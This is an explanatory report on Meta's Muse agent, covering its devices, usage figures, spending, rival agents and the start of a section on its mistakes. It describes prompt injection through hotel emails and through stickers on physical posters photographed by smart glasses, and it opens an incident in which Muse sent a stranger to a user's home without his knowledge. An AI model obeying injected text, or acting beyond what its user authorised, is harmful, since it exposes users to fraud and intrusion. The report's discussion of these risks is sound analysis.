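Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to take her father to a concert in Nashville in late November. He uses a wheelchair, and she wants to spend no more than $1,200. The family, the trip and Muse's choices are invented, but Meta or the press has described each of the abilities.

1. She explains the plan to Muse aloud while walking the dog. With the launch version, she would have typed it.
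2. Muse checks her calendar through a connector, as it could at launch. Her father's medical appointments are in a spreadsheet on her Mac. Before the Mac app, she would have had to upload the file or copy out the dates. Muse can now open the spreadsheet itself, provided she has allowed it to and the Mac is awake.
3. Muse looks for wheelchair spaces at the concert through the Ticketmaster connector. The launch version would have searched the website in its browser. If the connector doesn't cover wheelchair spaces, Muse still has to do that.
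4. Muse reads the websites of three hotels. None makes clear whether the shower has a step, so Muse drafts a question to each hotel. She approves the messages, and Muse sends them from its own address. At launch, she would have had to let it send email from her account or write to the hotels herself.
5. Two hotels reply. Muse has to treat their emails as information about showers, even if one contains a sentence that looks like an instruction to an AI.
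6. Muse proposes a hotel, flights and tickets for $1,140 in total. She approves each payment, and Muse pays with single-use card numbers. Connect changed nothing here.
7. Muse books a table near the venue through OpenTable and plays the singer's albums on Spotify while she packs. Muse could have booked the table at launch too, but it would have used the restaurant's website.
8. The airline moves the outward flight back by three hours and emails her. Muse can read her inbox, so it finds the notice and moves the dinner to a later time.

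The additions save her the most work in the second and fourth steps, where she would otherwise have to move information between Muse and her own computer or mailbox. The connectors make the bookings quicker and less likely to fail. Muse still depends on the same model, approvals and cards to choose well and pay safely.

A trip is also a harder test than a costume, because its parts depend on one another. If Muse pays for the flights and the last wheelchair space then sells out, the woman has two plane tickets for a concert she can't attend. A careful agent would reserve a hotel room that she can cancel, confirm that the wheelchair spaces and flights are both available, and only then ask her to pay for them in quick succession. Muse Spark 1.3's computer-use test gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, but the woman may have to pay for whatever Muse has booked even if she can't use it.

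## Muse on smart glasses, VR glasses and the Muse Charm

At first, people could use Muse only through phones, browsers and computers, most of which other companies control. At Connect, Meta promised to bring the agent to three kinds of its own devices: smart glasses, VR glasses and the Muse Charm. By early December 2026, the Charm was on sale, the VR glasses were still months from release, and Muse had probably not yet reached the smart glasses.

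Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so glasses with a tiny battery can reach the same agent as a laptop. The devices differ in what they can sense and how much they can show the user before Muse acts.

The specifications below come mainly from Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) and Meta's own pages. The battery figures are for different kinds of use, so they are only roughly comparable.

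| Device | Sensors | Display | Battery life | Price | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Microphones | None | 12 hours | From $349 | 13 October 2026 |
| Meta Glasses | Camera, microphones | None | Over 8 hours | From $299 | Before Connect |
| Ray-Ban Meta, third generation | Camera, six microphones | None | 9 hours | From $449 | Announced at Connect |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Camera, microphones, wristband | Small, in one lens | Up to 6 hours | $799 at launch | September 2025 |
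| Meta VR Glasses | Cameras facing the room | 5K, covering both eyes | Up to 3 hours of video | $1,299 | Spring 2027 |
| Muse Charm | Two cameras, microphones, fingerprint sensor | Touchscreen of about 2 inches | Up to 24 hours | $299 | December 2026 |

### Smart glasses with and without cameras

Meta's smart glasses look like ordinary glasses or sunglasses. Their speakers play sound without covering the ears, and wearers use the glasses for calls, music and questions to Meta AI. Most models also have a camera. The cheapest camera models carry Meta's own brand, and Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban.

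At Connect, Meta introduced a third generation of its Ray-Ban camera glasses, with a slimmer frame, a 12-megapixel camera and a dedicated button for Meta AI. They have six microphones, one more than before, which eliminate 90% of background noise, according to Ubergizmo. Clear sound matters more when a spoken request can trigger a purchase, because "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse on a windy street. The glasses will also use the microphones to amplify the sounds around the wearer, much like a hearing aid, for $149 or as part of a subscription. American regulators have cleared this feature.

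The new audio models have no camera, come in two styles and weigh slightly less than the camera models. In *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain*, Fried (2026) describes them as glasses for people who want an assistant and open-air sound without the cost and "potential creepiness" of a camera. They cost $100 less than the new Ray-Bans with a camera but $50 more than Meta's own-brand pair, so buyers may have to pay extra to avoid a camera.

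Giving up the camera may be a small loss for many wearers. In Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), analyst Avi Greengart writes that he uses his own camera glasses mostly for podcasts rather than photos.

A fourth model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display, has a small screen in one lens and a wristband that detects finger movements. It went on sale in the United States in September 2025, and Meta planned to bring it to Canada, France, Italy and the UK in early 2026. At Connect, Meta was still saying the international release would begin shortly. The glasses had been sold out in the United States almost since launch, but Meta said supply there was catching up with demand. Greengart's pair has mostly stayed in a drawer because the glasses support only a narrow range of prescriptions.

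### How Muse would use what the wearer sees

Unlike a phone, glasses have a camera that points where the wearer is looking and leaves both hands free, though a phone's camera and microphones are usually better. When the wearer asks about something in view, the glasses can already send a picture to Meta AI, which answers the question. Muse could also take a follow-up action.

Suppose a man carrying two bags of shopping passes a poster for a choir concert. This example assumes that the glasses will handle pictures for Muse much as they do for Meta AI.

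1. He says, "Get two tickets for this if I'm free." The glasses take a photo and send it to Meta's cloud through his phone.
2. The language model reads the choir's name, the date and the venue from the photo.
3. Muse checks his calendar through a connector and finds the ticket seller's website.
4. Muse chooses two seats. Sentinel holds back the payment until he approves it.
5. He hears a spoken summary of the order, and either agrees aloud or puts down the shopping and looks at his phone.

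With the audio glasses, he would have to read the poster out loud. The glasses give Muse no input that a phone and earbuds don't already provide, though they save him from taking the phone out.

Checking the order, the last step, is awkward because most of the glasses have no screen. The Display model could show the seats and the price in the lens. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, gives the example of booking a flight while jogging. This demonstrates the convenience well, but it would be hard to check the baggage rules while jogging.

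Cameras also allow prompt injection through text in the physical world. Anyone can put up a sign or stick a label on a poster, and the words enter the model's input when the user photographs them. Sentinel should still stop an unauthorised payment, as it would if the words had come from a web page. It would help less if the sticker replaced the ticket seller's address with a fraudulent seller's, because the man did ask for tickets and might approve the payment himself.

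Meta previewed Muse on the glasses at Connect but declined to give a date more precise than "in the coming months", according to Fried. On 5 November, Meta still described voice conversations with Muse on the glasses as a future feature. On 3 December, Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026) called the Charm "the first physical device that helps you talk to your Muse", so Muse probably hadn't reached the glasses by then.

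### The VR glasses

Meta's current VR headset, the Quest 3, weighs about half a kilogram, with most of that weight hanging from the front of the wearer's face. The VR glasses that Meta previewed on 23 September weigh about 100 grams, largely because Meta moved the battery and storage into a separate puck connected by a cable.

Greengart calls the result "astonishingly thin and light". The cable is a drawback because it can catch on things and the wearer has to carry the puck or leave it on a desk. The battery lasts up to three hours when playing high-resolution video, enough for a long film but not for a day's work without recharging.

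Cameras on the outside film the room, and the displays show the wearer that video in full colour, a technique called passthrough. Software can add virtual objects to the video, such as a large screen above a real desk. The glasses can mirror the display of a Mac or PC and run existing Quest games. Alex Himel, Meta's vice-president of wearables, told Axios that virtual reality and augmented reality, which adds images to a view of the real world, were starting to converge into glasses sooner than expected.

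The main benefit of the VR glasses for Muse would be more display space. A phone can show one hotel at a time, but the glasses could show three side by side, each with its cancellation rules underneath. The wearer could also read a whole order before approving it, which is hard on a device without a screen. A large monitor already offers much of this for much less than the glasses' $1,299 price.

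Unlike a monitor, VR glasses have cameras, which must run for as long as the wearer wants to see the room, whereas smart glasses can take a single photo when the wearer asks a question. If Meta gave Muse access to the VR glasses' video, the agent could follow a whole repair and point out that a part was on backwards. But Muse would also receive video of far more of the wearer's home than the repair required.

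Meta also writes the headset's operating system, the software that starts programs, draws their windows and controls what each can access. On a Mac, Muse depends on permissions that Apple controls. If Muse is part of the headset's operating system, it could open a program, move a window or read what is on display under rules set by Meta. A wearer could say "put the budget next to the video call", and the system could supply the data Muse needs to identify those windows.

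The same arrangement removes an outside check. When Muse read notification previews on Jason Aten's Mac, Apple could respond by tightening macOS. On the VR glasses, Meta would both run the agent and police it. A person who refused Muse permission to view their Mac's screen might then mirror that screen into the glasses, where Muse could read it if Meta let the agent see everything on display. Before the release in spring 2027, Meta will have to decide whether Muse sees all windows or only those a wearer shares with it.

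### The Muse Charm from keynote to release

Zuckerberg presented the Charm at Connect as an alternative for people who aren't wearing smart glasses. He called it "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and said it could also show the agent what was going on around the user. Several journalists compared it to a Tamagotchi, the 1990s keyring toy with a virtual pet on its screen. Meta said the Charm would be on sale by December.

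On 19 November, *Meta's Muse Charm will reportedly cost $300* (Campbell, 2026) reported the device's price and a free Verizon data plan. Orders opened in the US on 1 December, and the device reached Meta Lab stores two days later.

Outside those shops, buyers have to order the Charm through Muse. Bell (2026) reported on the first day, in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, that buyers ask for one in the app and the agent places the order in the chat. This makes some sense, because the device is useless without Muse. It also turns the agent into a sales channel for Meta's hardware. A user who asks Muse whether the Charm is worth $299 is consulting a system built by the company that sells it.

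The Charm is about the size of an Apple Watch, and its touchscreen mostly shows the Muse mascot. The owner controls it mainly by pressing a button on the side and speaking, according to the MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). It has one camera on the front and another on the back. Ubergizmo reports that the fingerprint sensor lets the owner start a conversation, or have Muse look at something, without unlocking a phone. The casing keeps out light rain and spills, but swimming with the Charm would ruin it.

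Owners need an iPhone or Android phone and two apps to set up the Charm, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026). After that, the Charm connects over Wi-Fi or Verizon's 5G network, and the phone can stay at home. The Charm can do very little without a signal.

Meta's product page shows the Charm taking notes in a meeting, suggesting an indoor activity for a rainy weekend, and reminding its owner to leave for a birthday party and bring the cake. In another picture, the price of a flight to Rome has dropped and Muse offers to book it. The two-inch screen has room for the new price, but hardly for the departure airport, the stopover length and the baggage fee as well. For anything complicated, a careful owner will want to open the phone app, losing most of the time saved by using the Charm's button.

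The Charm's $299 price includes 12 months of cellular service. *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* (Hale, 2026) reports that the small print requires owners to activate the plan by the end of 2027 and bars them from moving it to another account. Meta and Verizon haven't published a price for the second year, so people buying a Charm this month don't know what they will pay to keep the service. At $10 a month, roughly what American networks charge for smartwatch service, two further years would add $240 and nearly double the cost of the device. The actual price could be higher or lower.

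Meta says the Charm's battery lasts 24 hours. By 5 December the device had been in shops for only two days, so reviews could not yet show whether the battery still lasts a day after months of use or whether owners keep carrying it.

### Earlier AI gadgets

The best-known predecessor is the Ai Pin from Humane, a company founded by former Apple employees. The Ai Pin clipped to the wearer's clothes, answered questions aloud and projected text onto the palm of the hand. It cost $699 plus $24 a month when it went on sale in 2024. Reviewers found it slow, often wrong and prone to overheating, and the projection was hard to read in sunlight. HP bought most of Humane's assets in February 2025. At the end of that month, the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers and nearly all their functions stopped working.

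The Rabbit R1, a small orange box with a screen and a button, also came out in 2024. It was much cheaper, at $199 with no subscription. Like Meta, Rabbit promised an AI that would operate apps for its owner. But at launch the R1 worked with only four services, including Spotify and Uber. Reviewers found it unreliable even with those, and anyone with a phone could do the same things faster.

Both companies sold hardware before they had an assistant that people wanted, whereas Meta started with the assistant. Muse had reached the top of Apple's App Store by the time of Connect, according to Greengart, and existing users can try every task on their phones before they spend $299. The Charm also has a conventional screen instead of a projector like the Ai Pin's. So the two most obvious causes of the earlier failures apply much less, if at all.

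Humane's customers also found that a cloud device is worth little after its maker abandons it. Meta is in no danger of running out of money, but it has dropped hardware before, including the Portal, a video-calling device. In *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, Siegler (2026) calls Meta's attempts to disrupt the iPhone quixotic. The examples include the HTC First, a "Facebook phone" from 2013 that flopped, and virtual reality, on which Meta has spent more than $100 billion.

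### Whether a phone or watch already suffices

Meta's main argument for the Charm is speed. To tell Muse to buy milk using a phone, a person has to take it out, unlock it, find the app and tap the phone icon to start talking. With the Charm they press one button, and Meta promises on its page that there are "No apps to open". Even a few seconds' delay can put people off making small requests, and an agent is more useful if people use it for passing thoughts as well as important ones.

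Meta also suggests that owners leave their phones behind. The idea is attractive, though slightly strange coming from the owner of Instagram, and it suits people who find their phones distracting but still want to get things done while they are out. A parent at a playground, for example, could ask Muse to move a dentist's appointment without being drawn into unread messages.

There is a strong case for using a phone instead of the Charm. A phone already has microphones, cameras and a screen large enough to check an order, and the Muse app has had voice since November. Most people will carry a phone anyway for messages, maps and tickets, so the Charm is one more thing to charge and lose. Recent iPhones also have a button that owners can set to open a chosen app. A watch with its own cellular connection is about as small as the Charm and harder to leave behind, because it is worn on the wrist.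 Most watches lack a camera, but few of the requests in Meta's pictures need one.

The Charm gives Meta control that the phone and the watch can't. Apple decides how an app may start on an iPhone or an Apple Watch, and it keeps the quickest routes for its own assistant, Siri. The Charm's button is reserved for Muse. This is a better explanation of why Meta would want to make the device than of why a person would want to buy one. OpenAI and Apple are also working on small AI devices, so Meta is not alone in thinking that a market exists, though all three companies have their own reasons to hope for one.

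The Charm costs $299 plus an unknown monthly fee, and it saves a few seconds per request for someone who usually has a phone within reach. That is poor value unless they make requests very often. It is better value for people who want to spend part of the day without a phone, and for people whose hands or eyesight make a phone awkward to use. The first owners have to start paying for the connection in December 2027, which will be a useful test of its value.

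### Bystanders and cameras

Smart glasses can film people who, unlike the wearer, haven't agreed to Meta's terms. Greengart describes a backlash against AI-enabled cameras, driven partly by people who use smart glasses to film strangers in public. Sales of the Ray-Ban models have continued to rise despite the backlash.

Face recognition shows why glasses worry people more than phones do. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face-search website and other public sources, and could look up the names and home addresses of people they met. They had to write software to link these searches, but an agent with a browser can link them by itself. Meta would therefore need to make Muse refuse when a wearer looks at a stranger and asks who it is.

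Meta says its camera glasses have "built-in safeguards to respect the privacy of people around you". The most visible is a small light that comes on while the glasses record. It protects only people who notice it and know what it means, and few people may notice it in bright sunshine.

At Connect, Meta offered two more responses to the backlash. The audio glasses have no camera, but Greengart thinks Meta started work on them well before the backlash began, to make a lighter and cheaper product. They help bystanders only when a buyer chooses them over a camera model, and a bystander may not be able to tell the two apart from across a train carriage.

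Meta's other answer is Private Processing, which it is preparing for the glasses. The system is meant to protect data even while cloud computers process it, and Fried compares it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Bystanders would benefit if it kept Meta's staff from looking at the footage. But the wearer would still have the video and could post it, which is what most people who dislike the glasses fear.

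Greengart wants Meta to explain its design fully, and to guarantee that the glasses can't record when nobody is wearing them or without a signal to others, and that neither Meta nor its contractors can view the footage. He also suggests that when a wearer only asks the AI about something in view, the system should use the image to answer and never keep it in a form a person could view. Apple takes this approach with new summary tools on its watch. Meta can't apply it to everything, since taking photos and videos is a large part of why people buy the glasses. But it would suit Muse well, because the man who wants concert tickets doesn't need the picture of the poster once Muse has read the date.

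The Charm raises the same concerns. People have begun to recognise camera glasses, but few would suspect a keyring on a meeting table. When the Charm takes notes for its owner, it listens to everyone in the room, and several American states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. TechSpot notes that Meta hasn't said how long it keeps the audio.

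## Why Meta put Muse at the centre, and how it compares with rival agents

Zuckerberg opened and closed the Connect keynote with Muse, which he called "the centerpiece of our vision for what we're building". Siegler (2026) noted in *The M-pire Strikes Back* that he barely mentioned Facebook in between. Zuckerberg predicted that billions of people would use Muse as their personal superintelligence "in the coming years", but gave no more specific date.

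Meta took its name in 2021 from the metaverse, shared virtual worlds where Zuckerberg expected people to work and meet. According to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, he admitted on stage that he had expected virtual reality and the metaverse to reach the mass market before AI did. He now said AI "will be much bigger and more important", so Meta had turned to building "the best devices for personal superintelligence".

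This gave the glasses and the headset a new purpose. Meta had been developing both for years before Muse existed, and buyers could reasonably ask what VR glasses were for. Zuckerberg now presents both devices as ways to reach the agent. On stage, he asked his smart glasses to book a meeting with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. The demonstration worked, unlike some of the previous year's live demonstrations, but booking a meeting with a colleague is a simple task that a phone could have handled.

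In October, Meta also said it would shift some investment from Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division, to AI.

### How many people use Muse

At Connect, Zuckerberg said that "millions" of people had tried Muse. The day before, The Information had reported that just over 500,000 people used it in its first week. Both figures can be true because they cover different periods and measure different things.

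| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 14 September | Over 500,000 | People who used Muse in its first week |
| 21 September | 2.5 million | Downloads of the phone apps |
| 23 September | "Millions" | People who had ever tried Muse |
| About 1 October | Over 3 million | People who gave Muse at least one prompt in a week |
| About 1 October | Over 4 million | People who used Muse in any way in a week |
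| 21 October | Over 10 million | People who had ever set up an agent |
| Early December | 510,000 a day | Downloads, averaged over 30 days |

Most of the early growth came after the first week. Muse reached first place on Apple's American App Store on 18 September, ahead of ChatGPT, and three days later it had passed 2.5 million downloads, according to Sensor Tower estimates collected by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Zuckerberg's "millions" was therefore just about plausible on 23 September. But his number is cumulative, so it includes everyone who tried Muse once and stopped using it.

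The App Store rank is a weak measure of use because it mainly reflects how fast people are currently downloading an app. About 730,000 American downloads were enough to put Muse on top. Parekh compares Muse's first 13 days with 3.1 million downloads for ChatGPT, 400,000 for Claude and 200,000 for Grok over the same stretch. ChatGPT's lead would probably be larger if only iPhone downloads were compared, since its app reached the iPhone two months before Android, while Muse launched on both at once.

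Early downloads are also a poor predictor of later use. Claude had one of the slower starts in that comparison, but its share of Americans' daily use of AI apps rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, according to Apptopia, an app analytics firm. It slipped to 14.4% in August.

The number of people who come back is better evidence. *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported both milestones on 1 October. The weekly figure matches internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which separates people who gave Muse a prompt from the larger group who used it in some way. With a chatbot, the two groups would be nearly the same. But an agent can work for weeks on a goal that its user typed once, so counting prompts may miss some people who benefit from it. The wider count may include some who only glanced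 at a suggestion.

Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent by 21 October. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that a quarter of them used it daily. Zuckerberg called this "more than twice the level that Threads started at". Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, reached 100 million users in five days, so he can't have meant sign-ups. He probably meant the share of users who came back every day.

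金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, relays the latest figures from Sensor Tower and the bank Morgan Stanley. Daily downloads averaged about 510,000 over the 30 days to early December, nearly double the 260,000 of Muse's first month. About 70% came from outside the United States, leaving roughly 150,000 a day from within it. Americans accounted for nearly all of the first month's downloads, so US daily downloads have fallen by about two-fifths and the growth has come from other countries.

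Muse was by then available in the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia, Britain and Brazil. Morgan Stanley estimates that these countries have more than 700 million people online. These are people who could install Muse, although the Chinese headline calls them "users". On 7 December, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) added the European Union to the list of places where Muse is available.

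Retention has also improved. The share of new users still using Muse a week after installing it rose from 30% on 20 September to 45% on 4 December, and the share still using it after two weeks rose from 23% to 37%. Facebook's figures are 43% and 38%. The September figures came two days after Muse topped the App Store, when many people must have installed it out of curiosity, so part of the rise may reflect a change in who was installing it. Even so, keeping more than a third of new users for two weeks is a good result for an app that asks for access to their email, though two weeks is short for a product that Meta advertises for year-long goals.

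### What Meta spends

Capital spending is money for things that last for years, which at Meta now means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The company spent $72.2 billion in 2025. When it published that year's results, Meta (2026) forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. It has since raised the bottom of the range several times, and by October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, nearly double what it spent in 2025.

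Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone. That is 54 cents for every dollar of revenue. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash, $2.1 billion less than its capital spending. A year earlier it had $10.6 billion left over.

Reality Labs has been losing money for much longer. It lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter, bringing its total losses to nearly $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, according to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

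One year of capital spending will therefore exceed everything Reality Labs has lost since 2021. Unlike those losses, the spending buys data centres that will work for years and can do other jobs if Muse fails. Meta also uses its computers to train its models and choose which advertisements people see. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the roughly $140 billion is for Muse.

### How Muse could make money

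Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue. Muse has no advertising, so Meta needs another way to earn money from it.

Subscriptions have contributed very little so far. The analytics firm Appfigures, which Parekh cites, estimated that Muse earned about $27,000 in its first 11 days after the app stores took their share, compared with $175,000 for SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. If the stores kept 30%, that equals about 1,900 people paying for the $20 plan. The estimate excludes web payments, and few people would reach the free limit in their first 11 days. But Wang expects the free tier to satisfy nearly everyone, so subscriptions were never likely to cover most of Muse's costs.

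Meta's larger hope is commission, the small fee on transactions that Zuckerberg mentioned at Connect. On the October call he said businesses would pay it when Muse helps them complete a sale. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had already taken this approach when they introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, charging the merchant a small fee and the shopper nothing.

According to Zuckerberg, shopping is the most common use of Muse, the average purchase is over $200, and Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Zuckerberg also said Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, had never seen as much activity from any other service. A few flights and laptops could pull the average purchase well above what most people spend. Meta hasn't published the number of purchases, how many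 buyers returned items, or how many would have bought the same item without Muse.

Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps, and that he expects Muse to earn even more per user. If "several hundred" means $300 and each purchase costs $200, a 3% fee would earn Meta $6 per purchase. To match that $300, each user would have to buy something through Muse about once a week, spending $10,000 a year. At 10%, fifteen purchases a year would be enough. Meta hasn't announced a rate. Many shops keep only a few per cent of a sale as profit and would struggle to pay 10%, so Zuckerberg's forecast seems to require either that people let Muse do most of their shopping or that businesses pay for it much as they pay for advertising now.

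Shops might be willing to pay Meta a commission because it is due only after a sale, whereas they pay for Facebook advertisements without knowing whether anyone will buy. The danger is that they come to depend on Meta for their customers. Osmonbekov points out that if people stop browsing and leave the search to Muse, Meta gains influence over which sellers they find. Fried reports that shares in consumer brands fell in September because investors had a similar fear, that customers would stop being loyal to those brands.

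Meta is also working with Walmart, the online shop platform Shopify and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard way for a shopper's agent to deal with a business's agent. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said she expects agents to stop "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". She conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven", because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

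### The sceptics' case

Many investors took Muse's early success as proof that Meta's spending on AI would pay off. Meta's shares rose by more than 20% between the launch and Connect, including 11% in a single day. Parekh, who describes that reaction, is more cautious. He writes that downloads are not the same as use or revenue, and he regards most of the hardware shown at Connect as "science projects" for early adopters.

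The sceptics' main worry predates Muse. In the autumn of 2025, Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* described investors as doubting Meta's judgment on AI after a "scarring" misallocation of capital to Reality Labs, although the firm's own analysts were less pessimistic. Zuckerberg was also sure of the metaverse, renamed the company after it and spent heavily before many customers had arrived. But Muse had 10 million users within six weeks, which the metaverse never came near, and they didn't need to buy a headset.

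The cost of running Muse is a harder problem. An agent that works for hours uses far more computing power than a feed of photographs, and Meta gives most of that computing power away. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg replied on the October call that Muse would need a great deal of computing power in the near term, but that Meta expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient and that it would be profitable at scale. He said Meta was building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years.

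Going from 10 million users to a billion is a hundredfold increase, so if each user costs a tenth as much, the total bill still grows tenfold. Muse therefore needs substantial revenue per user well before it reaches a billion people, and Meta has not yet begun to collect the fee meant to provide it. Users may also ask for more as the agent improves, which would use up part of the saving.

Others doubt that people want such an agent at all. Moore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, dismisses Muse as a product "designed by people who don't do real work" that would take the life out of its users' lives. This criticism is somewhat persuasive when Muse plans a dinner party down to the menu, since some people enjoy doing that themselves, but less so when it disputes a phone bill. The retention figures suggest that a good number of people have found chores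 they are glad to hand over.

Siegler is impressed by the keynote but thinks distrust of Meta is a big problem for a product that needs access to so much of a person's life. Hours before the October results, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. Zuckerberg takes the number of people connecting their email and calendars as a sign that they trust Muse's security. But most of them can't judge that security for themselves, so the number only shows that they are willing to take the risk.

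Siegler also doubts that Muse will stay free of advertising, because Zuckerberg described only Meta's current plan and the app contains a feed where advertisements would fit. If commissions disappoint, advertising would be the obvious alternative, since Meta will have a very large computing bill and already has a highly experienced advertising sales force.

### Six agents side by side

Other companies have agents that can do much of what Muse does. These companies change names, prices and limits every few months, so the dates in this table matter. The Muse row describes the agent as of December 2026. The Siri row describes Siri's long-standing functions, and the other rows give each agent's terms when its company released it or extended it to the public.

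| Agent | Tasks | Access to accounts | Price | Availability | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta), December 2026 | Shopping, bookings, email, long-term goals | Connectors, browser, Mac apps | Free, with paid plans | Eight countries, then the EU | Phone, web, WhatsApp, Mac, Muse Charm |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | Research, forms, bookings, documents | Connectors, browser | Paid plans from $20 a month | At first outside the EU | Phone, web, computer |
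| Gemini Agent (Google), November 2025 | Sorting email, research, bookings | Gmail, Google Calendar, browser | $250 a month | United States | Web |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic), January 2026 | Files, reports, office work | Chosen folders, connectors, browser | Paid plans from $20 a month | Subscribers, as a preview | Mac first |
| Siri (Apple) | Messages, reminders, actions inside apps | Apple's apps and others that support it | Free with the device | Most large markets | iPhone, Mac, Apple Watch, speakers |
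| Alexa+ (Amazon), February 2026 | Shopping, smart home, bookings | Amazon account, linked services | Free with Prime, otherwise $20 a month | United States | Echo speakers, Fire TV, phone, web |

Price was Muse's clearest advantage over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which first offered their agents to paying customers. Anyone can try Muse on an errand without first deciding whether it is worth $240 a year. Google soon widened access by letting subscribers on a cheaper plan, at about $20 a month, have Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser from January 2026.

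The agents also suit different kinds of work. Anthropic designed Cowork for documents and files, so it is better suited to turning forty receipts into a spreadsheet than to ordering a Halloween costume. Muse and Alexa+ are the closest in purpose, since both handle shopping and household errands. OpenAI's agents, including the newer ChatGPT Work, fall between Cowork and these two.

### Where Meta has the advantage

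About 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day. WhatsApp users can use Muse there without learning a new program. No other company in the table has a messaging service as widely used outside the United States, which should help Meta as it brings Muse to Brazil, Mexico and Europe.

Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Reason Why Meta's Muse Is No. 1 AI App*, notes that Muse overtook ChatGPT in the App Store without beating it on any benchmark. Most people won't notice the difference between two good models when booking a table, so they are more likely to choose an agent because it is free and easy to find.

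Meta's reach is a limited advantage, though. The 10 million people who had set up Muse by October were fewer than one in 300 of those who use Meta's apps daily. Muse was available in only a few countries, but signing up also takes more than it did for Threads. People joined Threads quickly when they only had to sign in with Instagram, while Muse users are asked for much more, including an email account and a payment card. OpenAI can also find customers without Meta's apps, since ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

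Smart glasses could become a stronger advantage once Muse reaches them, since Meta sells more of them than anyone else.

### Where rivals have the advantage

Apple and Google control the phones on which most people use Muse. Apple reserves the quickest routes for Siri and can also let it use functions inside other apps that Muse can't reach. But Apple has been slow to use this advantage. It postponed a more capable Siri in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to build the next version on Google's Gemini models. If Siri becomes good at errands, many iPhone owners may never look for another agent, even if Muse is somewhat better.

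Google has the broadest set of advantages. Its agent can work with Gmail, Google Calendar, Chrome and Android, all of which Google owns. In early 2026 it also began letting Gemini operate some food-delivery and taxi apps on recent Samsung and Google phones. Muse users can connect their Google accounts, but Google sets the terms of that connection and could tighten them, so Muse depends on a competitor to serve people who rely on Gmail.

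Amazon has gone further and refuses to let Muse shop on its site. This is a serious gap in an agent used mainly for shopping, because Amazon accounts for roughly two-fifths of American online retail. Amazon has reasons to keep out other companies' agents, which don't look at the advertisements on its pages and can compare its prices with other retailers'. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a browser agent that bought things on Amazon.

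Meta responded at Connect by signing up Amazon's competitors, including Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair. These retailers sell most of what a household buys, but someone who wants the lowest price can't rely on Muse to check Amazon, the largest shop. Alexa+ can search Amazon thoroughly, but Amazon has every reason to keep the sale on its own site. Three of Meta's partners, Walmart, Wayfair and Shopify, also helped Google develop its own shopping standard, which Google announced in January 2026.

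OpenAI and Anthropic have neither a phone nor a shop, but they have had stronger models. The difference is small for a short errand but grows with the length of the job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, those figures rise to 90% and 61%. These figures are too low for real agents, which can notice and correct some of their errors, but a slightly better model can still be much better at a long job such as organising a wedding.

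Muse is the easiest agent to try for an American who wants occasional help with shopping and bookings, provided they are comfortable giving Meta the access it needs and don't buy everything from Amazon. People who live in Gmail have good reason to look at Google's agent first, and those who mainly want help with documents will probably do better with OpenAI or Anthropic. Switching later takes some effort, because a new agent lacks the connections, permissions and memories built up in the old one. That gives Meta a reason to sign people up early and for free, before Apple and Google make full use of the phones they control.

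## Mistakes, security flaws and privacy objections

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

On 28 September, five days after the Connect keynote, news sites reported that Muse had sent a stranger to a user's home without his knowledge. The user, Matt Robb, reviews consumer technology in Toronto. He had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment.

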